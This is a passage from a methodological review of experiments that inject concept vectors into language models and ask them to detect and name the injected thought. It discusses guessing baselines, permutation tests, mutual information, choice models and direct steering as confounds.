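The guessing figures for layer 70 are upper limits because they use Qwen's highest claim rate at any layer. Even on the generous count, the observed rates are at least 15 times what guessing would produce. Guessing would reach 13.9% only if Qwen's average guess matched at least 212 concepts, about a quarter of the list.

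The grading instructions gave "animal" as a correct answer for "deer", so "person" might also pass for actor, dentist, nephew, sheriff and more than 90 others. A model that said "person" on every trial could be right over 12% of the time. But it would be wrong on the other 700 or so concepts, which would make "person" by far its most common wrong name. The most common wrong name was "apple", so this probably doesn't explain most of the correct answers. Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge that the grader was sometimes too permissive, and in a later experiment they searched the answers for the concept word itself.

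### Ten typical nouns

The same guessing habit can score much better on another list. Suppose an experimenter injects only apple, dog, house, tree, water, car, sun, book, cat and chair, and the model has no information about which one was injected. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Guess | Guessing prior | Share of trials, equal | Contribution | Share of trials, unequal | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
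| Apple | 50% | 10% | 5.0 points | 30% | 15.0 points |
| The other nine, together | 42% | 10% each | 4.2 points | 7.8% each | 3.3 points |
| Words not on the list | 8% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Expected hit rate | | | 9.2% | | 18.3% |

With exact matching, this model scores 9.2% when the experimenter injects all ten nouns equally often. It scores 18.3% when apple makes up 30% of the trials, because apple is also its most common guess. With the 821-concept list, half of its guesses would be "apple" and always wrong, because apple is not on the list.

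An experimenter might create such a match by accident, for example by choosing "simple, familiar words" for a first test, or by dropping concepts that the model never detects. Running the same number of trials for each concept removes the problem if grading requires the exact word. The problem can remain under lenient grading, because one guess may count as correct for several concepts on the list.

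The prompt can also make the guesses match the injections. In their second experiment, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's reply "Ok." with the concept they were about to inject, such as "Bread." At layer 35, Qwen's rate of correct names rose from 6.1% to 23.8%. The share of answers claiming an injection rose by at most 11.4 percentage points at any layer, which fits their view that detecting and naming are separate. Qwen still never claimed an injection when there was none. With this prompt, however, 1/821 is no longer the success rate to expect from guessing. A model could name the concept correctly on a quarter of trials by repeating the odd word from its own earlier reply that often, without any information about its internal state.

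### Four ways to estimate the guessing prior

Human norms help most with words that a model rarely names, but they can greatly underestimate how often it gives its most frequent answers. "Apple" makes up 0.003% of the words in SUBTLEX-US but 74.8% of Qwen's wrong names, a share about 25,000 times as large.

**Naming without an injection** measures the model's own guesses, but the result depends on the wording of the request, so it is best to use the injection prompt and leave out the injection. When Lederman and Mahowald read Qwen's word probabilities from its intermediate layers on this prompt, "apple" never exceeded 0.014%. But these readings come just before the model says whether it detects anything, so an experimenter who wants its guess has to use forced identification.

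Even the trial number in the prompt can change what a model guesses. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Gemma 3 27B makes no false claims when the trial is numbered from 1 to 10, but that "Trial 30" reliably makes it falsely report an injected thought about apples. An estimate of the guessing prior therefore needs to use the same trial numbers as the main experiment.

**Wrong answers** come from the experiment's own prompt and injections, and every experiment already has them, but they leave out the guesses that happened to be correct. In the invented list where apple makes up 30% of the trials, the model guesses "apple" half the time, but "apple" is only 43% of its wrong names. If the model really has no information, we can correct for this by measuring how often it says each word on trials where a different word was injected. This gives 50% for "apple".

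With lenient grading, estimating this count requires the words the model actually said, because the wrong answers exclude related guesses as well as exact matches. If the model has information on some trials, its wrong answers come mostly from the others, where the evidence was weak or the model's preference for its favourite word was too strong. The wrong answers may therefore overstate how often the model would say "apple" if it had no information.

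**Forced naming under random vectors** disturbs the model without injecting a chosen concept. The experimenter adds a vector that points in a random direction, writes the start of the answer so that the model has to name something, and records the name. Without the forced start there may be few names to record, since Gemma 3 27B did not report any of the random vectors that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added during its answers. In Lindsey's tests, Claude Opus 4.1 detected no random vectors until they were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, which is four times the strength in his main test. At that size it detected 9 in 100.

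Claude's names for random vectors and reversed concept vectors included "mirror", "water", "home", "Pennsylvania" and "awareness", and Lindsey saw no pattern in them. "Mirrors" is on his list of 50 concepts, so at least one of these names could have counted as correct in the main experiment. He suspects that Claude invented the names, but a random vector could also point partly towards some word and make the model say it. Using a new random vector on each trial spreads this effect over many words.

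| Estimate | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human norms | Cover very rare guesses | Miss one model's favourite words |
| Naming without an injection | Measures the model directly | Depends on the wording, and nothing disturbs the model |
| Wrong answers | Same prompt and injections | Leave out correct and related guesses |
| Forced naming under random vectors | Same prompt and a similar disturbance | The vectors may favour some words themselves |

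Forced naming under random vectors is probably the best of the four for estimating the hit rate, because it comes closest to the conditions of a real trial. The random vectors should be about as long as the concept vectors, since a model may guess differently when the disturbance is stronger.

### Shuffling the injected concepts

A permutation test gives a baseline without a separate estimate of the guessing prior. The researcher keeps the model's answers in place, shuffles the injected concepts among the trials, and counts the matches again. Shuffling breaks any link between injection and answer but doesn't change how often the model gives each answer. In an invented example, the model says "apple" four times in six trials and is right three times.

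| Trial | Injected | Model's answer | Correct? | Injected, after one shuffle | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple | Apple | Yes | River | No |
| 2 | Dog | Dog | Yes | Bread | No |
| 3 | Dust | Dust | Yes | Chair | No |
| 4 | Bread | Apple | No | Apple | Yes |
| 5 | Chair | Apple | No | Dog | No |
| 6 | River | Apple | No | Dust | No |

Six concepts can be arranged in 720 ways. Of these arrangements, 192 give no matches, 360 give one, 144 give two and 24 give three. The average is one match, or 17%. Three matches occur in 3.3% of the arrangements, so a score this high would be unusual if the answers had nothing to do with the injections. A model that said "apple" on all six trials would get exactly one match in every arrangement, so its one correct answer would not be evidence that the injection affected what it said.

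The shuffled average also gives a rough correction for guessing. If the model knows the answer on a share *k* of trials and guesses on the rest, and *E* is the hit rate for guesses, the observed hit rate *H* is *k* + (1 − *k*)*E*. Solving for *k* gives:

k = (H − E) / (1 − E)

In the example, *k* is (0.50 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17), or 40%. This assumes that the model either knows the concept or knows nothing about it, which Broadbent's and Morton's analyses of human listeners made doubtful. If the model instead combines weak evidence with a preference on every trial, no fixed share of its answers are guesses, and *k* is only a corrected score.

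Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran a simple version of this control by scoring Gemma's 150 answers against unrelated concepts from the list, and found no matches. At a nominal chance of 0.7% per answer, pure guessing would produce only about one match in 150, so a single pairing can't measure the guessing rate precisely. Zero matches in 150 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, still far below the 34.7% for the real pairs. Shuffling the same answers thousands of times would give a more precise average with almost no extra compute.

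The baseline also depends on how the researcher scores a match. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues compared three methods with human judgments of 307 pairs of concepts and answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, exact matching scored 0.92, two language models acting as judges scored 0.93 and 0.95, and the comparison of meanings that produced the 34.7% scored 0.65. The judges' identification rates were within three percentage points of the rate from comparing meanings, so the choice mattered little in that study. It could matter a great deal with a more lenient grader. The researcher also has to apply the same grader to the shuffled pairs, which is manageable if each distinct pair of concept and answer is graded once and the result reused.

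Repeated trials with one concept are not independent, just as many listeners' guesses at one target were not. A researcher should therefore shuffle whole concepts, so that all the "bread" trials are relabeled "dust" together. *Latent Introspection* follows the same principle when it tests whether the prompts that improve detection also improve identification. Its 24 prompts combine four descriptions of the experiment with six background documents. The test rearranges whole descriptions and whole documents, and 0.7% of the 17,280 possible arrangements give a correlation as strong as the real one (0.68).

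A significant result shows that the names depend on the injected concepts in some way. In the experiment where the model's own earlier reply contained the concept, a model that repeated the word would easily produce a significant result, because shuffling separates the injected concept from the prompt that revealed it. A direct steering effect could also produce one.

### Counting the bits

Mutual information measures the same dependence without counting any particular answer as correct. It is the difference between how uncertain the model's answer is overall and how uncertain it remains once the injected concept is known:

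I = H(named) − H(named | injected)

Here *H* is entropy, the uncertainty in bits. If the possible answers have probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, *H* is −Σ *q* log₂ *q*. An answer that never changes has an entropy of 0 bits, and an even choice between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit. As an invented example, suppose an experimenter injects the concept "bread" 50 times and the concept "dust" 50 times into each of four models.

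| Model | Answers when bread was injected | Answers when dust was injected | Correct | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "bread" | 50 bread, 0 dust | 50 bread, 0 dust | 50% | 0 bits |
| Guesses evenly | 25 bread, 25 dust | 25 bread, 25 dust | 50% | 0 bits |
| Prefers "bread" but has some information | 45 bread, 5 dust | 25 bread, 25 dust | 70% | 0.15 bits |
| Always says the other word | 0 bread, 50 dust | 50 bread, 0 dust | 0% | 1 bit |

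The third model answers "bread" 70% of the time, so the entropy of its answers is 0.88 bits. When the experimenter injects bread, it answers "bread" 90% of the time, and the entropy is 0.47 bits. When the experimenter injects dust, its answers split evenly, and the entropy is 1 bit. The average of these two entropies is 0.73 bits, which is 0.15 bits less than 0.88.

The last model never names the right concept, but its answers identify the injected concept perfectly. A model that output "fruit" whenever the experimenter injected lemon, and at no other time, would also score well on mutual information, whether or not a grader accepted "fruit". Mutual information can therefore reveal partial information about the injection that a hit rate misses. It doesn't measure whether the answers are sensible, so it can supplement the hit rate but not replace it.

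In *Latent Introspection*, the model picks from a numbered list of nine concepts and a "no injection" option, which the experimenters shuffle to cancel any preference for particular positions. Mutual information rises from 0.61 bits with the plain prompt to 1.05 bits with a document explaining how a model could introspect. The best of the 24 prompts reaches 1.66 bits out of a possible 3.17, but that figure is optimistic because it was selected as the highest. The experimenters calculate the bits from answer probabilities at a layer just before the end of the network, where the signal is stronger than in the final output, so the model's written answers may carry less information.

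Mutual information calculated from few answers is too high. By a standard approximation, the average excess for *R* injected concepts, *C* possible answers and *n* trials is (*R* − 1)(*C* − 1) / (2*n* ln 2) bits. With nine concepts, nine answers and 90 trials, a model with no information would appear to have about 0.5 bits. *Latent Introspection* avoids most of this error by working from probabilities.

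An experiment with one answer per concept is the extreme case. Knowing the concept then leaves no uncertainty about the answer, so the calculated mutual information equals the full entropy of the answers, even if the model chose them at random. Lederman and Mahowald ran one trial per concept at each layer and strength, so their data would need pooling or grouping before this calculation made sense. Shuffling helps here too, because the average mutual information of the shuffled data shows how much of the figure for the unshuffled data is excess.

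### A model of the choice

The hit rate, the permutation test and mutual information all show whether names depend on the injection. None of them shows how much of an answer comes from a preference for common words, how much from a rough idea of the concept's meaning, and how much from the concept itself. A choice model estimates these parts together. In this one, the probability that the model names word *j* when the experimenter has injected concept *i* is

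P(j | i) ∝ exp(βx_j + γs_ij + δ[i = j])

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side must be divided by its total over all the words the model could name. The norms for word *j*, such as its Zipf value and concreteness, are *x_j*. The similarity in meaning between *i* and *j* is *s_ij*, which could run from 0 for unrelated words to 1 for the same word. The bracket [i = j] is 1 when the model names the injected concept exactly, and 0 otherwise.

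Each norm's β measures how strongly that norm influences guesses. If β for the Zipf value is 0.7, a word ten times as common is about twice as likely to be guessed (e^0.7 ≈ 2), other things being equal. γ measures how far the injection shifts answers towards related words, such as "cake" for bread. δ measures the injection's additional effect on the exact concept, so a δ of 1 multiplies that concept's odds by 2.7.

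If γ and δ are both zero, the model is only guessing. If γ is positive and δ is zero, the model gets the general kind of thing right but has no special tendency to name the exact concept. Lederman and Mahowald's content-agnostic hypothesis predicts a γ close to zero.

In an example with invented numbers, the only possible names are "apple", "bread" and "dust", with βx values of 3, 1.5 and 0. The value of γ is 2 and that of δ is 1. Apple and bread have a similarity of 0.4, and dust has a similarity of 0.1 to both.

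| Situation | "Apple" | "Bread" | "Dust" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information (γ = δ = 0) | 78.6% | 17.5% | 3.9% |
| Bread injected | 32.9% | 66.2% | 0.9% |
| Dust injected | 49.0% | 10.9% | 40.1% |

The injection adds the same amount to the correct word in both cases, yet the model names bread correctly 66% of the time and dust only 40%. Morton found the same pattern in people listening to words in noise. When γ is zero, the choice model is the same as his, because exp(βx) is the initial strength of a word and e^δ is the factor by which the evidence multiplies it.

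Fitting the statistical model requires the names the language model gave, not just a grader's verdicts, and a list of the words it could have named. To allow for a favourite such as Qwen's "apple", researchers can give that word its own term or, better, replace βx_j with the logarithm of the guessing prior measured under random vectors. The norms are then needed only for words that come up too rarely to measure. The margins of error also have to account for repeated trials with the same concept.

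Direct steering can also produce a positive δ, so a positive δ does not show that the model read its own state. Like the choice model, a language model turns scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by the total. A vector that adds 3 to the score of its own word therefore has the same effect as a δ of 3. A vector that also raises the scores of related words produces a positive γ.

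A researcher could remove part of the steering effect by adding another term to the model for how strongly each injected vector would favour each word if it reached the output unchanged. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* calculates this quantity for each concept's own name, except for the 81 of its 500 concepts that have no single-token name. Any remaining δ would still include indirect steering, since the vector can change other activations between injection and output that then favour the word.

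## Are models right mostly about the words they would guess anyway?

Models name injected concepts much more often than they would by blind guessing, but their preferences may still determine which concepts they get right. If so, their correct answers should be concentrated among the common, concrete, typical words they tend to guess. That pattern would not prove that a model was only guessing, because a preference for a word also helps the model identify it from weak evidence, as it does for people listening to words in noise. But if a model does as well or better on words it rarely guesses, preferences can't explain its success. Three experiments have results for separate concepts or kinds of concept, and the results differ on which ones models get right.

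### Claude does best on abstract nouns

Lindsey compared five categories of word in Claude Opus 4.1, with 50 entries in each: famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. He used the layer and strength that had worked best in the main experiment. The model succeeded at least sometimes in every category, but it did best on abstract nouns such as "justice", "betrayal" and "tradition".

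A guesser drawn to concrete words would show the opposite pattern and do best on concrete nouns. The abstract list includes "equality", which scores 1.41 out of 5 for concreteness, while the concrete list has things like hats, keys and shoes. The closest evidence of what Opus 4.1 would guess is from the version of Claude Opus 4 that gave false alarms. Besides "apple" and "elephant", it named an umbrella, a carousel, a chair, paint, a vacation and the colour blue. Most of these are things people can see or touch, and "chair" would have been correct for one of the concrete nouns. If Opus 4.1 has similar habits, guessing should have helped it most with concrete nouns.

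The grading may explain part of abstract nouns' advantage, because the grader accepted closely related concepts. Lindsey's word lists include freedom, liberty, independence, democracy and rights, so a model that always said "freedom" might pass on five of the 50 abstract nouns, or 10%, while one that always said "chair" might pass on three words (chairs, desks and tables), or 6%. Vague answers also fit abstract nouns better. When Lindsey injected "secrecy" in the main experiment, Opus 4.1 suggested something "related to concealment, hiddenness, or privacy", which a lenient grader could accept without the word itself.

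Lindsey's method of making the vectors may also have favoured abstract nouns by giving them more distinctive vectors. He subtracted the average activations of 100 words, most of them concrete, such as gondolas, pottery and bacon. The subtraction removes much of what hats and keys share with other physical objects, but it removes less from "justice", which keeps whatever distinguishes an abstract idea from an object.

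The comparison is also imprecise because each category has only 50 words. A difference between 30% and 20%, for example, would be only slightly larger than one standard error. And because success required both detecting and naming the concept, the model may have detected abstract concepts more often without being better at naming them.

### From garlic to silk

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues added 450 concepts from 20 categories to Lindsey's 50 and ran 100 trials with each in Gemma 3 27B. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100% across concepts, with a mean of 38.2% and a median of 30.0%. The model detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63. Chance alone can't produce such a wide range, because the standard error for a concept with 100 trials is at most five percentage points.

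The model detected garlic in every trial, chocolate in 99%, trees in 97% and bread in 91%. Concreteness alone doesn't explain these results, because the model never detected silk, pillows, mirrors or monuments, just as it never detected irony, karma or skepticism. Macar, Yang and colleagues describe the well-detected concepts as concrete, distinctive and rich in sensory detail, and the concrete ones that the model missed as generic. This is their impression from the lists, and none of the predictors they report is a word norm. A researcher could test the impression by looking up the 500 concepts in published tables of word norms.

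Naming accuracy is more relevant here than detection, because guessing a word cannot directly explain differences in detection. When the model claimed an injection, it named the right concept 46.9% of the time for concepts it seldom detected and 66.1% of the time for those it detected in at least 90% of trials. The grader again accepted related concepts, but guessing would reach even 46.9% only if the average guess counted as correct for nearly half of the concepts.

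Identification therefore improves with detection, probably because some vectors give the model a stronger signal for both. The figures leave out the 63 concepts that the model never detected, because it had to name a concept only when it claimed an injection. These trials could not show, for example, whether "mirrors" is a frequent or a rare guess. Requiring the model to name a concept even when it detects no injection would provide the missing data.

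Some of the vectors Gemma missed still affected what it wrote. It denied an injection with both the mirrors and irony vectors, but with mirrors it mused about "the inherent limitations of self-perception", and with irony it compared itself to a character in a philosophical joke. The silk vector had no visible effect. Macar, Yang and colleagues suggest that irony fitted into the model's reasoning too naturally to register as an anomaly. The same may be true of mirrors, since the conversation was already about a model examining its own thoughts.

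If this is right, word associations could have opposite effects on guessing and detection. A model is likely to guess a word that people associate with "mind" or "thought", because the prompt suggests it. But the association also makes the word's vector less out of place in the conversation, and so perhaps harder to detect. A researcher who compared success rates with free-association norms might find no relationship because the two effects cancelled out.

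*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* found differences between concepts in a task where the model does not have to name a word. The experimenters injected a concept at one of ten positions in the text, and the model had to give the label of that position or answer "none". The three models' average accuracy was between 44% and 66%, compared with 10% for an even guess, and they located some concepts more accurately than others. The vectors for the better-located concepts produced stronger responses in the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that influence whether the model reports a change. The vectors' effects differed more in how closely they matched what these heads respond to than in their size. Since the correct answer was a position, a preference for certain words could not have caused these differences. The differences may understate how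 much concepts vary, because the experimenters kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in a preliminary test.

### A model that prefers "programming"

The third data set, from *Latent Introspection*, shows both a strong preference and real information about the injected concept. The paper tests Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a Qwen model specialized for coding. The experiment injected a concept vector in layers 21 to 42 while the model processed the first message and a fixed reply, then removed it before asking for the concept's number on the shuffled list of nine concepts and a "no injection" option. Because the vector was gone and the answer was a number, the vector could not raise the score of its own word in the answer.

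The percentages below are average probabilities at layer 62 of 64, calculated without the "no injection" option. They all come from one prompt, which included both the document on how a model could introspect and an accurate statement that concepts could be injected into the activations. The middle column is calculated from the published averages, which include each concept's own trials.

| Concept | Named when injected | Named when another concept was injected | Lift |
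|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 38.9% | 0.6% | 8.1 |
| Fear | 10.2% | 0.5% | 6.6 |
| Creativity | 4.2% | 0.9% | 3.4 |
| Truth | 95.6% | 24.1% | 3.0 |
| Programming | 99.7% | 35.9% | 2.3 |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.1 |
| Music | 11.8% | 5.6% | 1.9 |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0 |
| Death | 5.9% | 11.3% | 0.6 |

The model almost always identified programming, but it also gave that answer on more than a third of the trials with other concepts. "Programming" and "truth" together account for 76% of its wrong answers and 73% of its right ones. So its right answers are mostly words it would give anyway. But guessing alone could average at most 11.1%, so it does not explain the model's average of 29.7%.

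Lift is how often the model names a concept when that concept is injected, divided by how often it names the concept across all trials. The model answered "programming" on 99.7% of the trials where that concept was injected and on 43.0% of all trials, so its lift is 99.7 / 43.0, or 2.3. A lift of 1 means that injecting the concept doesn't change how often the model names it.

A frequent answer cannot have a high lift. Even if the model answered "programming" on every trial where that concept was injected, the lift could not exceed 100 / 43.0, also about 2.3. "Love" has a much higher limit because the model rarely says it. Comparing odds (the chance of giving an answer divided by the chance of not giving it) avoids this limit. The odds of "programming" rise roughly 600-fold, from about 0.56 when the experimenters inject another concept to about 340 when they inject programming. The odds of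 "love" rise about 110-fold when they inject love. The model therefore seems to have more information about love when judged by lift, but more about programming when judged by odds. Both comparisons are rough, since the vectors for other concepts may also favour "programming".

"Death" has a lift below 1 because the model named it less often when it was injected than when other concepts were. When the experimenters injected fear, the model answered "death" more often than "fear". Those answers are wrong, but death and fear are related, so the model may have had partial information. Similarly, when they injected love, the model answered "truth" more often than "love", although that connection is less obvious.

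The mutual information for this prompt is 1.05 bits, about as much as a model would convey by sorting the nine concepts perfectly into two equally likely groups. The model's answers are too uneven to reach the maximum of 3.17 bits. Their entropy, calculated from the rates over all trials, is about 2.06 bits, and mutual information cannot be higher than this. So the model conveyed about half the information it could have with answers this uneven.

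The prompt with the highest figure, 1.66 bits, used poetic language about concepts "echoing" through the model's processing and included a text on the history of introspection in human psychology. With this prompt, the model identified programming in 99.9% of trials, truth in 86% and death in 89%, compared with 5.9% in the table. It never identified cats or bread. The change for death shows that a vector can carry usable information even when the model scores low with one prompt.

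### A preference for abstract words

Cats and bread are the two plainest physical objects on the list, so a guesser drawn to common, concrete words should choose them often. But with the prompt used for the table, this model chose each of them only about 0.2% of the time when a different concept was injected. Broken vectors probably don't explain the failures. *Latent Introspection* checked that the vectors made the model talk about their concepts in ordinary use, and the cats vector did make it talk about cats.

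In open naming, Lederman and Mahowald found the opposite preference. Qwen3-235B mostly answered "apple", and Llama 3.1 405B's wrong names were also more concrete than the injected concepts (*d* = 0.25), more pleasant (*d* = 0.41) and more common (*d* = 0.41). The difference between these results and the nine-concept experiment could come from the models, since "programming" is an unsurprising favourite for a model specialized for code. It could also come from the task. A model choosing from a list may choose the item that best fits a conversation about an AI's internal states, and programming and truth fit better than bread. With only nine hand-picked concepts, two of them physical objects, the experiment can't show a general preference for abstract words, but it does show that researchers can't apply the guessing prior from one model's open answers to another model's choices from a list.

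How much information the answers contain also depends on the model and prompt. *Latent Introspection* reports at most 0.92 bits for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.19 bits for Qwen2.5-72B. Llama did best with a vague description and an unrelated text about gardening, while Qwen2.5-72B did best with the accurate description and meaningless filler text.

### Word norms can also predict the signal

If a model correctly names concrete concepts more often than abstract ones, it may prefer concrete words, but the vectors for concrete concepts may also carry a stronger signal. A stronger signal would make concreteness predict success even in a model with no preference for concrete words.

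Results from Gemma 3 27B give some evidence that models are right mostly about the words they would guess anyway. Macar, Yang and colleagues averaged the vectors of the concepts that the model detected at least 32% of the time, and subtracted the average for the other concepts. Vectors that pointed further along the resulting direction tended to be easier to detect (a rank correlation of about 0.6). Prompts about concrete objects produced activations on the well-detected side, with an average score of +2,661, while prompts about abstract concepts averaged −2,777.

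They then replaced the part of each vector that lies along this direction with the corresponding part from a randomly chosen concept in the other group. Detection rose from 8.8% to 34.2% for concepts the model usually missed and fell from 66.1% to 39.0% for concepts it usually detected. Exchanging the rest of the vector instead had similar effects (32.8% and 44.4%). Changing one part of the vector can thus make a concept much easier to detect, even though the word's published ratings stay the same.

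The relationship between concreteness and detection is probably not linear. After removing this direction from the vectors of well-detected concepts, Macar, Yang and colleagues found another that runs from concrete concepts (eagles, beetles) to abstract ones (probability, causality). Pushing the activations far enough toward either end made the model report an injection. Very concrete and very abstract vectors could therefore both be easier to detect than those in between, and an ordinary correlation between concreteness and detection would not show this. This might also help explain why Claude could do best on abstract nouns while the concepts Gemma detects best include garlic, though the two models may simply differ.

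*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also measures how directly a concept's vector points to its own word, which it calls verbalizability. This is the amount the vector would add to the word's score if it reached the output unchanged. If a word has several single-token spellings, such as "Bread" and "bread", the highest score counts. Among the 419 concepts with single-token names, verbalizability had a rank correlation of 0.605 with position along the detection direction. Vectors that point more directly to their own words therefore tend to lie further along this direction, which makes them easier to detect.

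The correlation with detection itself is only 0.367, not 0.605. A correlation of 0.367 accounts for 13% of the variance in the rankings, while 0.605 accounts for 37%. The length of the vector correlated only weakly with detection (−0.151). When Macar, Yang and colleagues rotated the vectors of poorly detected concepts towards the nearest output words, detection did not improve. So being easy to put into words is probably not what makes a vector detectable. It could still affect naming, since a vector that points to "garlic" needs less processing by the rest of the network to produce that word.

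If vectors for concrete words are more verbalizable, steering alone could make a model name those words correctly more often. Frequency could have a similar effect, since common words appear in more contexts during training and a model may represent them more clearly. Rare words are more likely to consist of several tokens, so a vector that favours the first token may not produce the whole word. These effects are plausible, but none of the three experiments measures them against published norms.

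### Comparing right and wrong uses of a name

One way to separate a model's preference for a word from the signal produced by injecting it is to count how often the model gives that word when the experimenter has injected a different one. A model that prefers the word will give it more often on these trials too, while a stronger signal makes the answer more frequent only on trials where that word was injected.

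Suppose a model names a common concept on 40% of trials where it is injected and on 4% of other trials. Injection therefore raises the odds of naming it 16-fold. Suppose the model names a rare concept on only 1% of trials where it isn't injected. If injecting the rare concept also raised the odds 16-fold, the model would name it on about 14% of the trials where it is injected. The gap between 40% and 14% would then come entirely from the model's preference for guessing the common concept. If the model actually names the injected rare concept on only 5% of trials, the odds have increased only about fivefold, so the rare concept has a weaker signal as well.

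With many concepts, a researcher can estimate both effects at once by extending the choice model. In its earlier form, δ was the extra effect of an injection on the exact concept, and it was the same for every word. Here it can change with the word's norm, *x*:

P(j | i) ∝ exp(βx_j + γs_ij + (δ₀ + δ₁x_i)[i = j])

As before, β measures how strongly the norm influences names on every trial. The new term δ₁ measures whether the injection helps more with words that score high on the norm. If frequency affects only the model's preferences, β is positive and δ₁ is zero, but if common words also have a stronger signal, both are positive. Nine concepts are too few to estimate δ₁ reliably, but 500 might be enough if the researcher kept every name the model gave, including the wrong ones. Adding each vector's verbalizability to the equation would show how much of δ₁ remains among words whose vectors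 point to their names equally directly.

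## Could the injected vector be putting the word in the model's mouth?

When a model names injected concepts far more often than it would by guessing, the injection must be affecting its answers, but the model may not have read its own state. Adding a bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely in a story or a weather report, and it can do the same in an answer about injected thoughts.

This direct steering effect can be large enough to produce a high score by itself. Suppose a model completes "The thought is about" with "bread" 0.01% of the time without the injection. If the vector adds 8 to the logit of "bread", the odds rise about 3,000-fold and the probability becomes 23%. The model now names bread 2,300 times as often as its guessing prior predicts, and a permutation test would show that its answers depend on the injection. Yet the same vector might have raised the odds of "bread"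 just as much after an unrelated prompt such as "My sister's favourite word is".

### Two paths from the vector to the answer

Morris and Plunkett use the term "causal bypassing" for cases where an intervention leads to a correct report without going through the state the report describes. This problem can also arise with training, not just injection. Researchers found that models trained to take risks describe themselves as risk-seeking. The description may depend on the tendency, or the training may have produced each separately.

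Morris and Plunkett know of only one general remedy, which is to choose an intervention that could hardly lead to the right report except through the state being reported. Their example is a vector for text in capital letters. It has no obvious connection with the idea of an injection, so it is hard to see how it could make a model report an injection unless something in the model registered the change. A bread vector, however, could make a model say "bread" without anything in the model registering the change.

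The reader who doubted that even detection was safe imagined someone betting a playwright $1,000 that the word "aardvark" won't fit naturally into a play about a neuroscientist. In one scene, the neuroscientist stimulates a test subject's brain and asks whether the subject feels anything. The playwright has the subject answer "yes" so that the subject can then mention an aardvark. A steered model might likewise say "yes" as a lead-in to its concept. Lindsey's follow-up, which gave Claude another way to bring up a concept, counts against this. A stricter test, also proposed in the discussion, is to ask about one concept while injecting another.

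*Introspection or entropy?* reports a version of this test on 14 open models, including one with 235 billion parameters. The prompt asked, for example, whether the model had detected an injected thought about oceans, and the model could answer only "yes" or "no". The experimenter injected either the oceans vector or one of the five vectors least similar to it, such as masquerades. Across 50 concepts, no model favored "yes" significantly more when the injected concept matched the one in the prompt.

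A vector that favours the word "oceans" cannot directly produce the right answer here. The answers contained no detectable information about the concept, as we would expect if steering supplies the names in open answers. But the experiment covered seven depths and five strengths, and an average over all of them could hide an effect that occurs at only one.

### The right name comes late

Lederman and Mahowald believe that models detect the injection internally but get the concept right only because the vector steers their words. After the experiment that produced thousands of "apple" answers, they ran three more to test whether detecting an injection and naming its concept are separable.

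In Experiment 2, the concept's own name replaced the model's "Ok." before the question. The table adds the results for Llama and shows the layers where this change raised each rate most.

| Model | Layer | Measure | After "Ok." | After the concept's name | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 75 | Claimed an injection | 22.7% | 34.1% | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 35 | Named the concept | 6.1% | 23.8% | 17.7 points |
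| Llama 3.1 405B | 40 | Claimed an injection | 28.7% | 36.5% | 7.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 40 | Named the concept | 8.1% | 17.4% | 9.3 points |

In both models, the visible word increased correct names by more than it increased claims of an injection, at every layer. An answer counts as naming the concept only if it claims an injection, so the extra claims can't account for all the extra correct names. On some trials, then, the model would have claimed an injection anyway, and the visible word changed the name it gave.

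A clue can therefore improve naming a lot without improving detection much. This doesn't show where the name comes from when there is no clue. Context also helped people name words in noise, even though they were using real evidence from the sound.

Experiment 3, which used only Qwen, stopped the injection at the end of the user's question and counted the answers that contained the concept word. The vector therefore no longer acted on the words as the model wrote them. The injection could still influence the answer, though, because each layer stores information about every token (its keys and values) for use in processing later tokens, and what was stored during the injection still carries its effects.

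Stopping the vector hardly changed detection. At layer 80, Qwen's rate of claimed injections was slightly higher when the vector had stopped (3.6%, against 2.4%). Stopping the vector made mentions of the concept much rarer for injections at layers 50 to 90, but made no significant difference at layers 20 to 40.

The drop at the later layers is good evidence of direct steering, since a vector added late goes through little processing before it reaches the output. The earlier layers fit the steering account less well. At layer 35, Qwen named the concept in 6.1% of its answers in the original experiment. If stopping the vector makes no difference there, its push on each new word can't be the main reason Qwen names the concept. The cause is probably already in the stored record when the question ends.

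For Experiment 4, Lederman and Mahowald chose early layers where Qwen most clearly distinguished its own case from another model's, and measured how far into the answer each name appeared. "Apple" and other wrong names came after about 12 words. Correct names came after about 15 words with injection at layer 20, and about 43 at layer 35. At one setting, a grader also judged 2,915 answers word by word. The model's decision on whether it detected an injection usually came first, often with its first word, followed by wrong names and then by correct ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model defaults to "apple" unless the steering is strong enough to change its answer.

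Steering could also make the model name the concept late, just because a longer answer gives the word more opportunities to appear. If the vector gives its word a 2% chance at each position, the word first appears at the fiftieth position on average, and 55% of 40-word answers contain it. Repeated exposures in a tachistoscope similarly gave people extra guesses. However, a model that described its state vaguely and then narrowed it down would also give the right name late, so the delay alone does not rule out access to that state.

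### Taking the vector away before asking

In the nine-concept experiment in *Latent Introspection*, the vector could not put its own word in the answer, because the injection ended before the question and the model answered with a number from a shuffled list. The model's answer probabilities still contained at least 0.52 bits of information about the concept with each of the 24 prompts.

General disturbance doesn't explain detection in this experiment either. Across 16 of the prompts, concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 21.1 percentage points, while random vectors of the same length raised it by 0.24.

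So some information about the concept reaches the answer even when the vector can't act on the concept's word. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognizes them. *Latent Introspection* acknowledges this limitation.

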